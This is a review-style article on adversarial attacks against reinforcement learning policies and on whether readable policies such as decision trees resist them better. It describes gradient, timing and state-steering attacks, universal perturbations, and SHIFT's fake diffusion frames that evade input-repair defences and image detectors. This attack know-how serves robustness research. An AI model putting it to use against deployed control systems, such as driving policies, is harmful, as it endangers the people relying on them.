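# Adversarial attacks on sequential decision policies, and whether interpretable policies resist them better

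## Policies, attackers and three ways to measure robustness

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. In each round, the agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, it learns a policy, the rule that maps its observations to actions. Learned policies play video games, steer simulated robots and, in research projects, manage power grids. Most are neural policies, in which a neural network represents the rule.

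A small, deliberate change to a neural network's input, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can change the output entirely. Researchers first studied such adversarial examples in image classifiers, and *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) showed that they also work against policies. For example, a slightly altered frame of the video game Pong can make a well-trained policy miss the ball.

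A separate line of research replaces the network with something a person can read and trace, such as a small decision tree or a short program, usually to make the policy easier to trust and to check formally. A readable policy is not necessarily harder to fool, since a clear rule can still fail on a single false sensor reading. Experiments are needed to tell whether such policies resist attacks better or are only easier to check, and understanding those experiments requires a few definitions.

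### The decision process

*Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) uses a task set in a square of four cells. The coordinates x and y both run from 0 to 2, so the cell centres lie at 0.5 and 1.5 on each axis. The agent can move right, left, up or down, and it earns a reward only when it acts in the goal cell at the bottom right.

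A Markov decision process is the mathematical model of such a task. It consists of a set of states (here the four cells), a set of actions, a reward function R, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution over starting states. A policy π picks an action in each state, or a probability for each action. Its return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less:

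J(π) = E[ R(s₀, π(s₀)) + γ R(s₁, π(s₁)) + γ² R(s₂, π(s₂)) + … ]

An agent that starts at the top left and takes a shortest route reaches the goal cell in two moves. If every action in that cell gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99, the agent's return is 0.99² + 0.99³ + …, or about 98.

Real agents usually act on an observation of the state, such as a camera frame or a GPS reading, rather than the state itself. A partially observable Markov decision process adds a function that links the two. The gap between state and observation is a nuisance in ordinary use, and it is also the easiest weakness for an attacker to exploit.

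### What an attacker can change, and what it knows

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas et al., 2024) sorts attacks by the part of this loop that the attacker changes, and illustrates most of them with a self-driving car. The attacker may falsify the sensor signals. It may change the action, so that the car steers at a slightly different angle from the one the policy chose. Or it may change the dynamics by shifting nearby cars or altering their speed, so that the same lane change leads to a different traffic situation.

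An observation attack changes what the policy observes but not the true state, so it has no effect unless it changes the policy's action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that plans its route from a wrong GPS position and drives into a wall. They model such attacks with a modified, state-adversarial decision process. A change to the dynamics, by contrast, alters the next state directly and so affects everything after it, as Schott and colleagues point out.

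An attacker may also be another agent. In a two-player game, both sides can observe the true state, and the opponent harms the victim through its actions in the shared environment, without access to the victim's sensors. An adversarial policy in this sense is an opponent or bystander trained to make the victim fail. The literature uses "robust" for all of these settings, which causes some confusion. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes false observations from worst-case dynamics and from hostile players. Attacks that corrupt rewards or dynamics while the agent is still learning, as in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), are a different problem and are not covered further here.

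Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the policy's full architecture and parameters. Against a neural network that knowledge is worth a great deal, because the attacker can compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which to nudge each input so as to do the most harm. The simplest such method, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

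Here x is the observation, L measures how far the policy's output departs from its original choice, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Computing the perturbation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the policy but can query it. Schott and colleagues estimate that this typically takes hundreds or thousands of queries for each altered observation. The attacker can also build a substitute model and attack that, hoping that the attack transfers to the original policy. A third option is to train an adversarial policy by reinforcement learning, which requires only playing against the victim.

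A budget means little without a norm, which measures the size of a change. The L∞ norm takes the largest change to any single input, so a budget of ε lets the attacker shift every pixel by ε at once. The L1 norm adds up all the changes, which favours a few large ones. In Pong, the best attack under an L1 budget was to draw a fake ball below the real one. The L2 norm, ordinary straight-line distance, lies between the two. Numerical results under different norms are not directly comparable.

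### How a sequence differs from a single prediction

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier gives a wrong label. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) explain in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* why this definition does not fit a policy. A reinforcement learning agent receives only rewards, which may arrive long after the actions that led to them, so there is no correct label at each step for the attacker to move the output away from. The attack's success is instead measured by how much it reduces the agent's return.

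Many wrong actions don't affect the reward. When the ball in Pong is far from the paddle, it hardly matters whether the paddle moves up or down. In Lin and colleagues' example, a perturbation at such a moment had no effect on the reward, but one made as the ball came close changed the action from up to down, and the agent lost the point. An attacker can therefore choose which steps to perturb, with 2^L possible choices in an episode of L steps. Perturbing fewer steps makes the attacker harder to detect.

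An agent's actions also affect which states it visits next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph does not affect how it labels the next. One bad action puts the agent in a state it would not otherwise have visited, perhaps one it rarely met in training, and changes its later observations even if the attacker does nothing more. An attacker who plans ahead can use this to lead the agent, step by step, towards a particular bad state.

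### Action radius, return under attack, certified return

These differences leave room for more than one measure of robustness. The action radius belongs to a single state. It is the smallest perturbation, in the L∞ norm unless stated, that changes the policy's action there. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, define this quantity (with the L2 norm) along with two others that concern whole episodes. Return under attack is the return that the policy earns while a specified attacker adds a perturbation δₜ, within the budget, to every observation:

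J_ε(π) = R(s₀, π(s₀ + δ₀)) + γ R(s₁, π(s₁ + δ₁)) + …

The attacker does not directly change the true states s₀, s₁ and so on, but the agent chooses the actions that lead from one to the next based on false information. Certified return is a proven lower bound on J_ε(π) that holds for any perturbations the attacker picks within the budget.

The measures are linked in one simple way. If the budget is smaller than the action radius in every state that the agent can reach, the attacker cannot change the first action, and therefore cannot change any later state or action, so the return is unchanged. Otherwise the measures can diverge, as the four-cell world shows. Without an attack, all three policies below take a shortest route to the goal, for a return of 98.0. The first is from Kohler and colleagues, and the other two are variations with awkward thresholds, invented for this example.

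| Policy | Smallest action radius | Mean action radius over the four cells | Return with random noise of up to 0.02 | Return against the worst attacker, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right if x ≤ 1, otherwise down | 0.5 | 0.5 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| B: right if x ≤ 0.51, otherwise down | 0.01 | 0.5 | 97.9 | 0 |
| C: right if x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1.49, otherwise down | 0.01 | 0.38 | 98.0 | 98.0 |

Policy B has the same mean radius as A, because its threshold is very close to the two left-hand cells and correspondingly far from the two on the right. But an attacker who reports x as 0.52 instead of 0.5 sends the agent down the left side and keeps it pressed against the bottom wall forever. Policy C has the lowest mean radius of the three but loses nothing to a small perturbation, because the only action that such a perturbation can change is the one at the top left, where going down first and going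 right first are equally good.

The noise column carries a warning too. Random errors barely hurt B, since the agent soon gets an honest enough reading and moves on, so anyone who tested B with noise alone would call it robust. Return under attack is always relative to the attacker that somebody happened to try, and a cleverer one may push it lower. A certified return errs the other way, because a loose proof can give a low number for a policy that no attacker could really hurt. The true worst case lies somewhere between the two. (In four cells one can follow every possible attack by hand, so the last column doubles as the best certified return.)

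None of these measures is very useful without the policy's return when it is not attacked. A policy that always moves down has an unlimited action radius, but from the top left it never reaches the goal. Zhang and colleagues make the point more sharply with a three-state world in which the attacker misreports each state as another. Under this attack, the policy that is optimal without an attacker has a return of zero, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected and does better.

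### Policies that a person can read

An interpretable policy class is a family of policies whose members a person can read and trace. A tree policy reaches its action through a sequence of threshold tests on input features. Policy A is one, with a single test:

```
if x ≤ 1: move right
otherwise: move down
```

A programmatic policy is a short program in a restricted language, which may do arithmetic as well as make comparisons. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print one for mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. Leaving out a third action (no push), which wins only when the car is already moving fast to the right, their program reduces to this:

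```
gap = 39.07 × velocity − 1.73 × position − 0.52
push right if gap > 0, otherwise push left
```

A concept bottleneck policy must pass its decision through named, human-readable quantities. In Pong, a network might estimate the quantity from the screen and leave the rest to a simple rule:

```
distance = ball height − paddle height
move up if distance > 0, otherwise move down
```

Readability is a matter of degree. Drawing on earlier interpretability work, Kohler and colleagues note that a person follows only one path through a tree to get an action, but that a very deep tree can be harder to understand as a whole than a compact network. They wrote out about 40,000 trees, linear rules and small networks in the same plain style of code, and used each one's running time and size in bytes as stand-ins for the human effort of reading it. Networks tended to earn the most reward on classic control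 tasks and trees on Atari games, and no single class gave the best balance of reward and readability on every task.

### Reasons to expect more robustness, and less

The argument that readable policies resist attacks better begins with the number of inputs. In a rule that adds up weighted inputs, an L∞ attacker with budget ε can shift the total by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With ten thousand pixels weighted 0.01 each, the attacker can shift the total by 100ε, although each pixel has little effect alone. Mountain car has only two inputs, but that does not make it safe. For a car at rest at position −0.5, the printed coefficients give an action radius of about 0.0085, which is a negligible error in position on a track 1.8 units long but about 12% of the car's top speed. This rule depends almost entirely on velocity, so an attacker needs to falsify only that input.

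Simple structure should help as well. A tree divides the space of observations into boxes, each with one action, so its action radius in a given state is the distance to the nearest box with a different action, which a computer can calculate exactly. This is part of what people mean when they call trees checkable. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes decision trees as arguably the easiest interpretable policies to verify. Ease of verification is also some of the appeal of distilling a neural policy into a tree, the standard way to get one. But an exact calculation can still show that a policy is fragile, as it would for policy B, whose action radius is 0.01.

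Hard thresholds, however, are an argument against trees. Policy B switches abruptly from moving right at x = 0.51 to moving down at x = 0.52. When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, a smooth network could respond to a small error with a small correction, but an ordinary tree could not. The objection is weaker when the policy chooses from a short list of actions, because a neural policy that picks its highest-scoring action also has hard boundaries, though they aren't written down anywhere.

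An attacker can read an interpretable policy as well as its owner can. Anyone who has policy B on paper knows which number to falsify and by how much. This may not be much of a disadvantage against a white-box attacker, who can get similar information from a neural network's gradient. But comparing trees with neural networks using gradient attacks is unfair, because a tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Attacks such as the fast gradient sign method will tend to fail against a tree whether or not it is robust, so surviving one is weak evidence of robustness.

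The capacity of a policy class, meaning the range of behaviour it can express, could help or hurt robustness. A small tree may be unable to represent a policy that is both good and robust. Similarly, *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) notes that training a network to be smooth can limit its expressive power and reduce its performance somewhat. Yet Schott and colleagues cite evidence that larger networks can be less robust, and that reducing the capacity of the deeper layers helps. Trees are also hard to learn. When Kohler and colleagues trained trees directly on the four-cell world, a standard learning algorithm found policy A in only 3% of runs, compared with 50% when it was not restricted to trees. A tree's fragility may therefore be due more to the training method than to the use of a tree.

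The inputs are the hardest thing to hold equal. Earlier tree methods needed hand-made features or structured data, and the Atari trees in Kohler and colleagues' comparison used lists of objects rather than pixels. A person or another network has to produce those lists from the screen. If a tree given object coordinates withstands attacks better than a network given raw pixels, the reason may be the tree or the coordinates. The vulnerability may also have only moved to whatever extracts the coordinates.

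## Atari games: small changes to the pixels

A policy that plays an Atari game from the screen has far more inputs than one that drives the mountain car. It usually receives the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. An L∞ attacker can change all of them slightly at once. In the first half of 2017, three groups published attacks on such policies, mostly using changes that a person would struggle to see. Their results are now out of date because attacks and defences have both changed, but much of the later work reuses their methods.

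### The fast gradient sign method for a policy

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, by Sandy Huang and colleagues, borrows its attack from image classification. A frame of Pong has no correct label to push the image away from, so the policy's own choice has to stand in. The method assumes that a well-trained policy usually prefers a good action, and treats the most probable action, a*, as the label. The loss is

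L(x) = −log π(a* | x)

where π(a* | x) is the probability that the policy gives to a* on frame x. The less probable a* becomes, the larger the loss.

A small perturbation η changes this loss by roughly the sum, over all pixels i, of ηᵢ × ∂L/∂xᵢ. An L∞ budget lets the attacker choose each ηᵢ independently between −ε and ε, so it can maximise each term separately. It sets ηᵢ = ε where the derivative is positive and ηᵢ = −ε where it is negative. This is the sign formula given earlier, and it raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives.

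Two actions are enough to see what the step does. Suppose the network computes a score for each action, z_up and z_down, converts the scores into probabilities, and currently prefers up. The gradient of L then points in the direction that raises z_down − z_up, so every pixel moves a little in favour of down. If the scores are weighted sums of the pixels, the action radius has an exact formula:

radius = (z_up − z_down) / Σᵢ |w_up,ᵢ − w_down,ᵢ|

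With 28,224 inputs and an average weight difference of 0.01, the denominator is about 282, so a budget of 0.001 overturns a preference of 0.28. A real network is not linear, so one step can fail to overturn the preference. But deep networks tend to be roughly linear over large regions, which is why such a crude method works as often as it does.

One of the training algorithms, the deep Q-network (DQN), needed a workaround. A DQN estimates a Q-value for each action, meaning the return the agent can expect after taking it, and the agent plays the action with the highest value. Like a tree's hard choices, this gives the attacker no useful gradient. Huang and colleagues therefore used a softmax to turn the Q-values into probabilities, where the probability of action a is exp(Q(x, a)) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all actions. They used the softmax only to compute the perturbation,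 and the agent still played its highest-valued action. This method requires the smooth Q-values from which the DQN's action is chosen, and a tree has no smooth values underlying its thresholds.

For an L2 budget, the best perturbation to first order is the gradient scaled to a length of ε√d, where d is the number of inputs. For an L1 budget of εd, the attacker ranks the pixels by the size of their derivatives and changes the highest-ranked ones as much as their range allows until the budget runs out. At ε = 0.001, the L1 budget is about 28, enough to turn 28 black pixels white.

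### What the first attacks achieved

Huang and colleagues attacked policies for Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained some with DQN and others with TRPO and A3C, two algorithms that learn action probabilities directly. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights, kept up to three of the best, and averaged the undiscounted return over ten episodes.

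In many cases, an L∞ budget of 0.001, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), cut the return by half or more. Grey levels in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so this perturbation is about a quarter of one level and is lost when the frame is saved in that format. An attacker therefore could not deliver it by changing what is on the screen or in front of the camera, and would have to alter the network's numerical input directly.

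At the same ε, L1 attacks did the most damage, by changing a few pixels a great deal. Policies trained with DQN were the most vulnerable, especially to L∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

The same experiments tested attackers without access to the target policy's weights. One knew the training algorithm and the network's architecture but not its random starting weights, so it trained its own policy and computed perturbations for that. Another did not know the algorithm either and used a policy trained with a different one. Attackers who knew less did less harm, but in most games even perturbations from a different algorithm cut the return significantly. With an L1 budget, they worked nearly as well as perturbations computed with full access to the target for most combinations of game and algorithm. All these policies shared one network architecture, so the experiments show transfer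 between differently trained networks of the same kind but provide no evidence about transfer to another class of policy, such as a tree.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, mapped the action boundary. They moved a frame step by step in the direction of a fast gradient sign perturbation computed with ε = 0.001, sampled the policy seven times at each point, and coloured the point by the most common action. Small movements could change the most common action drastically.

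### Choosing when to attack, and where to lead the agent

All of this treats each frame as a separate image. Lin and colleagues looked for the few steps at which a perturbation matters. Ideally the attacker would choose the steps and the perturbations together so as to minimise the return, subject to a limit on the number of steps. They judged that problem too hard to solve directly and used a rule of thumb:

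c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s), over all actions a

The attacker perturbs the frame only when c(s) reaches a threshold β, so raising β makes the attacks rarer. A mistake probably does a lot of harm when the policy strongly prefers one action, and little when it gives every action about the same probability. For DQN, the probabilities again come from a softmax over Q-values.

The perturbation is also more precisely targeted than a single gradient step, which makes the preferred action less likely but doesn't determine which action replaces it. Lin and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's iterative method, which searches for a small change that produces a chosen output, and they chose the action the policy ranked lowest. They stopped the search once every pixel's change was below 0.007, or slightly under two grey levels.

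Lin et al. (2017) tested DQN and A3C agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. On average, an attacker who perturbed 25% of the steps, chosen because the agent strongly preferred one action, did as much harm as one who perturbed them all. This result assumes that the agent has strong preferences at the steps that matter most in the game, which is reasonable for a well-trained agent but not for one whose confidence is unfounded.

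DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in most of these games, with Pong as the exception. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger agents may be more robust, since A3C generally plays better, but a comparison of two algorithms is weak evidence for this. The explanation also fits poorly with the earlier experiments, in which Pong was one of the games where DQN did particularly badly, although those experiments used a different attack.

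Their other attack, which they call the enchanting attack, leads the agent to a state of the attacker's choosing. It works in a loop:

1. A separate network, trained on video of the game, predicts the frame that a given sequence of actions will lead to.
2. The attacker samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final frames lie closest to the target frame, draws new sequences resembling those, and repeats.
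3. It perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence.
4. The game moves on by one step, and the attacker plans again from the new state, which lets it recover if the agent did not obey.

The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games when the target was fewer than 40 steps away. It did worse on Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies move at random and the video model predicts poorly. Lin and colleagues made each target by playing random actions from the starting point and recording where the game ended up, so every target was reachable. An attack counted as successful if the final frame resembled the target frame closely enough. Steering an agent into a rare catastrophe, which this experiment did not test, could be harder.

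### One perturbation for many frames and many games

An attacker who computes a new perturbation for every frame needs constant access to the policy and its observations. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2021) tested whether a single perturbation could be enough by taking a random frame from one episode, finding a direction in which the policy's action changes easily, and adding the same small shift in that direction to every frame of a different episode. The direction counts as highly sensitive if the return collapses while random noise of the same L2 size has almost no effect.

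The harm scale runs from 0, the policy's normal score, to 1, the score it would get by choosing the worst action at every step. The policies are a variant of DQN, and each figure is an average over ten episodes.

| Perturbation | BankHeist | RoadRunner | JamesBond | CrazyClimber | TimePilot | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed afresh for each frame | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
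| One direction, from one frame of the same game | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| One direction, from a frame of another game | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Random noise of the same size | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

In four of the six games, the single direction did more harm than perturbations tailored to each frame. In JamesBond, for example, tailored perturbations pushed the agent towards a different wrong action each time, but it still coped. The single direction kept pushing it towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear the obstacles. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed decisions switched to the same action, and the agent got stuck where almost any other action would have freed it. Repeating one mistake can lower the return more than making a series of unrelated ones, which is another reason why the number of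 changed actions is a poor substitute for the return.

Korkmaz attributes the shared directions to non-robust features, which are patterns in the pixels that help predict the best action but that a tiny change can erase or fake. If so, the patterns belong to the games, and any network trained on those games will learn them. The results fit this explanation, but the effect depends on the method used to find the direction. The directions in the table come from a method that favours sparse changes. With the Carlini and Wagner method, a direction from another game still ruined Pong and RoadRunner but scored under 0.04 on BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot, no better than noise. The policies are also all related to DQN, so the sensitivity could come partly from their shared type of network.

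Directions found on ordinary policies also harmed policies trained with Zhang and colleagues' method to resist perturbations. Within the same game, the harm was 0.40 on RoadRunner, 0.76 on BankHeist and 1.00 on Pong, while random noise caused at most 0.06. Korkmaz chose a perturbation size at which random noise was harmless, so a policy might fail this test and still resist perturbations within the budget used in its training.

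### Brightness, blur and a slight rotation

The attacks so far all need some neural policy from which to compute a gradient. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, applied the same ordinary image edits to every frame, without a gradient or any knowledge of the policy. The edits changed the brightness and contrast, blurred the picture, rotated or shifted it, altered its perspective, or added compression artefacts.

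In BankHeist, rotating the image by 1.4 degrees destroyed nearly the whole score. In Pong, shifting it by two pixels along one axis and one along the other made the agent lose every point. Across five games, such edits generally did at least as much harm as the Carlini and Wagner attack. They were also less noticeable in 27 of the 30 comparisons, according to a measure of perceptual similarity designed to match human judgement. But even a one-pixel shift can be very large in the L∞ norm, because a pixel at the edge of a white ball may change from black to white. A policy that withstands every perturbation within a small L∞ budget is therefore not guaranteed to withstand a slight shift in the camera's position.

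In the same paper, Korkmaz makes the bolder claim that adversarial training leaves policies less robust than ordinary training does. When every pixel was brightened by an amount between 3.1 and 20, the adversarially trained policy's performance collapsed almost completely, while the ordinary policy's performance barely dropped. Korkmaz attributes this to spatial frequency. Adversarial perturbations consist mostly of fine-grained changes, so training against them protects the policy from these but may make it more vulnerable to broad, smooth changes such as brightness.

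The evidence for the general claim is mixed. At the stronger settings used in the main comparison, nearly every edit ruined nearly every policy, however it was trained. The clearest difference favored adversarial training: blurring BankHeist cut the ordinary policy's score by 98% but barely affected one of the two adversarially trained policies. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) later tested several of these edits in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*. Under changed brightness and contrast, their ordinary Pong policy scored −21, the lowest possible, while one trained with Zhang and colleagues' method scored 11. On Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the policy trained with that method did better than the ordinary one under blur and worse under rotation. Adversarial training seems to change which edits a policy is vulnerable to, and which policy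 does better depends on the edit and its strength.

### False frames from a diffusion model

Sun and colleagues also tested DMBP, a defence that repairs the policy's input and leaves the policy itself unchanged. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. The model uses the agent's recent observations to reconstruct the frame the agent should be seeing. With DMBP, the Pong policy still scored 20 out of 21 under blur or changed brightness, 17.8 after a one-pixel shift and 14.6 after a one-degree rotation.

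Such a defence works because noise and tilted pictures do not look like the next frame of the game. The attack that the group published in November 2025, named SHIFT, supplies a frame that does. Its own diffusion model learns from normal play to generate the next frame from the previous four frames and the actions taken. During an attack, a gradient nudges the half-finished image towards a lower value of

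Q(s, π(s̃))

Here s is the true state and s̃ is the false frame, so the expression is the value, in the true state, of the action the agent takes when it sees the false frame. The attacker therefore tries to lower the expected return directly, whereas the fast gradient sign method only makes the agent less likely to choose its preferred action. A second network, trained to recognise genuine frames, keeps the false frame realistic.

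The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O starts from the true history and edits the scene, for instance by removing the pedestrians from a crosswalk. SHIFT-I starts from the false frames the agent has already seen and continues them into an imaginary episode, in which the car has already passed the crosswalk that is actually still ahead. The table gives average returns over ten runs. The no-attack column is for the ordinary DQN policy, and the percentages are the share of steps attacked.

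| Task | No attack | SHIFT-O at 100%, no defence | SHIFT-O at 100%, with DMBP | SHIFT-O at 25%, with DMBP | SHIFT-I at 100%, with DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −14.0 | −9.8 | −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −354.0 | −184.8 | 65.4 | −302.0 |
| AirSim driving | 40.3 | 9.8 | 20.8 | 22.8 | 6.2 |

The paper states that SHIFT breaks all known defences and lowers returns by more than 50%. That is true of much of the table but not of Freeway, where SHIFT-O lowered the defended policy's return by about a third when it attacked every step and by less than a tenth when it attacked 25% of steps. The Doom figure of −184.8 has a standard deviation of 232, so results varied widely between runs. Even so, older attacks lowered returns much less against the best defences. Against another diffusion-based defence on Freeway, a standard gradient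 attack with a budget of 15 grey levels left a return of 29.0, compared with 21.8 for SHIFT-O and 10.6 for SHIFT-I.

SHIFT decides when to attack using nearly the same rule as Lin and colleagues did in 2017, based on the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. At the 25% setting, SHIFT-O shows the agent the true frame whenever it is not attacking. SHIFT-I has to keep its imaginary episode going, so between attacks it still shows the agent invented frames but stops steering them.

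AirSim, a driving simulator, is the closest of these tasks to a camera-driven robot. The policy receives the view from a car's front camera in a simulated city, reduced to the same 84 by 84 grey pixels as an Atari frame. Even with DMBP, its return fell by about half under SHIFT-O and by 85% under SHIFT-I. In 2017, Huang and colleagues speculated that paint on a road might confuse a car's lane-following policy. SHIFT instead replaces the whole camera image in software. It would be hard to use on a real vehicle because it also needs the victim's policy, full knowledge of the defences and the true state at every moment, and takes about 0.2 seconds to generate a frame on a desktop graphics card.

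A readable policy should resist distorted frames better than false ones. As Sun and colleagues point out, changing the brightness of a Pong frame or shifting it doesn't change the distance between ball and paddle. A concept bottleneck policy that acts on this distance should be immune to such edits, as long as the network that reads the distance off the screen still reads it correctly. SHIFT would defeat the policy even if the network read every frame perfectly, because a frame that shows the ball somewhere else gives a false distance. The policy would then apply its rule as intended and miss the ball. Someone reviewing the episode afterwards could at least see which reading caused the miss.

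Detecting the false frames in time is harder. Two detectors that look for unusual jumps between consecutive frames missed both versions of SHIFT. A detector built to spot diffusion-generated images caught more than 95% of ordinary diffusion-generated images but fewer than 5% of SHIFT's. Each version still has a weakness. SHIFT-O can make objects vanish abruptly, which breaks the continuity of the scene. SHIFT-I's imaginary episodes are internally consistent but drift away from reality, so a single true observation, perhaps from a sensor that the attacker does not control, could expose them if it arrived before the crash.

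## Simulated robots: an attacker that plans over the whole episode

A simulated walking robot's policy receives a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and outputs a force for each motor. Most work in this area uses four robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper has one leg and 11 inputs, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two legs and 17 inputs each, and Ant has four legs and 111 inputs. They earn reward mainly by moving forward. An attacker can do great damage by choosing each false reading with the rest of the episode in mind, even though there are too few inputs to add up thousands of tiny changes, as it can with pixels in Atari.

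### The attacker's own decision problem

The state-adversarial Markov decision process, which Zhang and colleagues defined in 2020, adds to the ordinary model a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may report when the true state is s. With an L∞ budget of ε, B(s) contains every observation within ε of s. The attacker is a rule ν that picks one of these observations, ν(s). The policy acts on ν(s), but the reward and the next state depend on the true s.

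Suppose the policy π is fixed, and let V(s) be the return it still earns from state s onward when the attacker does its worst. V satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that may follow it:

V(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s̃) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The false observation s̃ appears only inside π. The V(s′) on the right-hand side includes all the harm the attacker will do later. When γ is below 1, repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for V converges to the unique solution.

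The attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The victim's policy is part of the environment, the attacker's actions are false observations, and the attacker's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore search for the attack.

A two-state example shows what planning adds. At state S, the correct action earns 10 and ends the episode. A false reading can make the agent take action x, which earns 4 and ends the episode, or action y, which earns 6 and leads to state T. At T, the correct action earns 4, and the action that the attacker can induce loses 20. There is no discounting. Working backwards, V(T) = min(4, −20) = −20, so V(S) = min(10, 4, 6 − 20) = −14. Attackers who compare the options at S differently reach different results:

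| What the attacker adds up for each action at S | Correct action | x | y | Its choice | Return it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward on this step | 10 | 4 | 6 | x | 4 |
| This reward plus later rewards without an attack | 10 | 4 | 6 + 4 = 10 | x | 4 |
| This reward plus later rewards under attack | 10 | 4 | 6 − 20 = −14 | y | −14 |

The victim's own Q-values describe a future without attacks, so attackers who rely on them make the comparison in the middle row and judge y to be as harmless as the correct action. The planner's advantage depends on attacking again at T, and an attacker limited to one false reading would do best with x. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) sort the older rule-of-thumb attacks into four types and prove that such methods can fail to find the strongest attack.

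### Why no single policy may be best

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is at least as good as every other from every state. Zhang and colleagues prove that when an attacker is present, there may be no such policy among stationary policies, which look only at the current observation. Their proof uses three states, but two are enough to see why.

Suppose a robot starts in room L or room R and acts once. It earns a reward of 1 for going left in L or right in R, and 0 otherwise. The attacker chooses which room the robot observes. Let the policy go left with probability p when it observes L and with probability q when it observes R. In room L, the attacker picks the observation that makes going left less likely, so the expected reward is min(p, q). In room R, it picks the one that makes going left more likely, so the expected reward is 1 − max(p, q). These two values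 add up to at most 1, so no policy can get 1 in both rooms. Always going left gives 1 in L and 0 in R, and always going right gives the reverse. Which policy is better depends on how often the robot starts in each room.

This problem can arise without a neural network. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* distinguishes a network's oversensitivity to its inputs from an intrinsic weakness in the policy, and demonstrates the latter in a small grid with a target worth +1 and traps worth −1. The policy is an exactly computed table that lists one action for each cell. Without an attacker, the agent goes straight to the target. An attacker who can report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one can keep sending the agent into a trap, so its undiscounted total reward falls without limit. Such a table is about as easy to interpret as a policy can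 be, but that does not protect it from this attack.

Memory helped in the same grid, where a solver for partially observable problems found a policy with eight memory states that earned close to the full reward under this attack. But the solver worked against one fixed attacker, and a new attacker trained against this policy might still succeed.

### A bound on the lost return

Zhang and colleagues also bound how much return the worst attacker can take. The bound depends on how far a false observation can shift the policy's action probabilities:

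max over s of [ V_clean(s) − V(s) ] ≤ α × max over s and s̃ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | s̃))

α = 2 [ 1 + γ / (1 − γ)² ] × max |R|

V_clean is the value without an attack. D is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

The bound is a very loose guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 19,802. Discounted returns then lie between −100 and 100, so no attacker can reduce the return by more than 200, and the bound is informative only if false readings shift the action probabilities by less than about 1%. An ordinary tree, or a neural policy that plays its highest-scoring action, always plays one definite action in a given state, so its distance is either 0 or 1. The bound is therefore useless for these policies as soon as the attacker can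 change the action in a single state. For Policy C in the four-cell world, for example, the bound is 19,802 and the true loss is zero.

The bound has been more useful for guiding training. It implies that a policy cannot lose much reward if its action probabilities hardly change under any perturbation within the attacker's budget, which motivates the smoothness penalty described below.

### Learning the attack by trial and error

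Solving the attacker's Bellman equation exactly is infeasible for a robot with continuous inputs, so the 2021 work on learned adversaries trains a neural network to attack. The network takes the true state as input and outputs a change Δ, clipped to the budget. The victim acts on s + Δ, and the attacker receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also trained the victims, improves the attacker over many episodes. The method needs no access to the victim's internals or gradients, so it would apply unchanged to a tree or a program.

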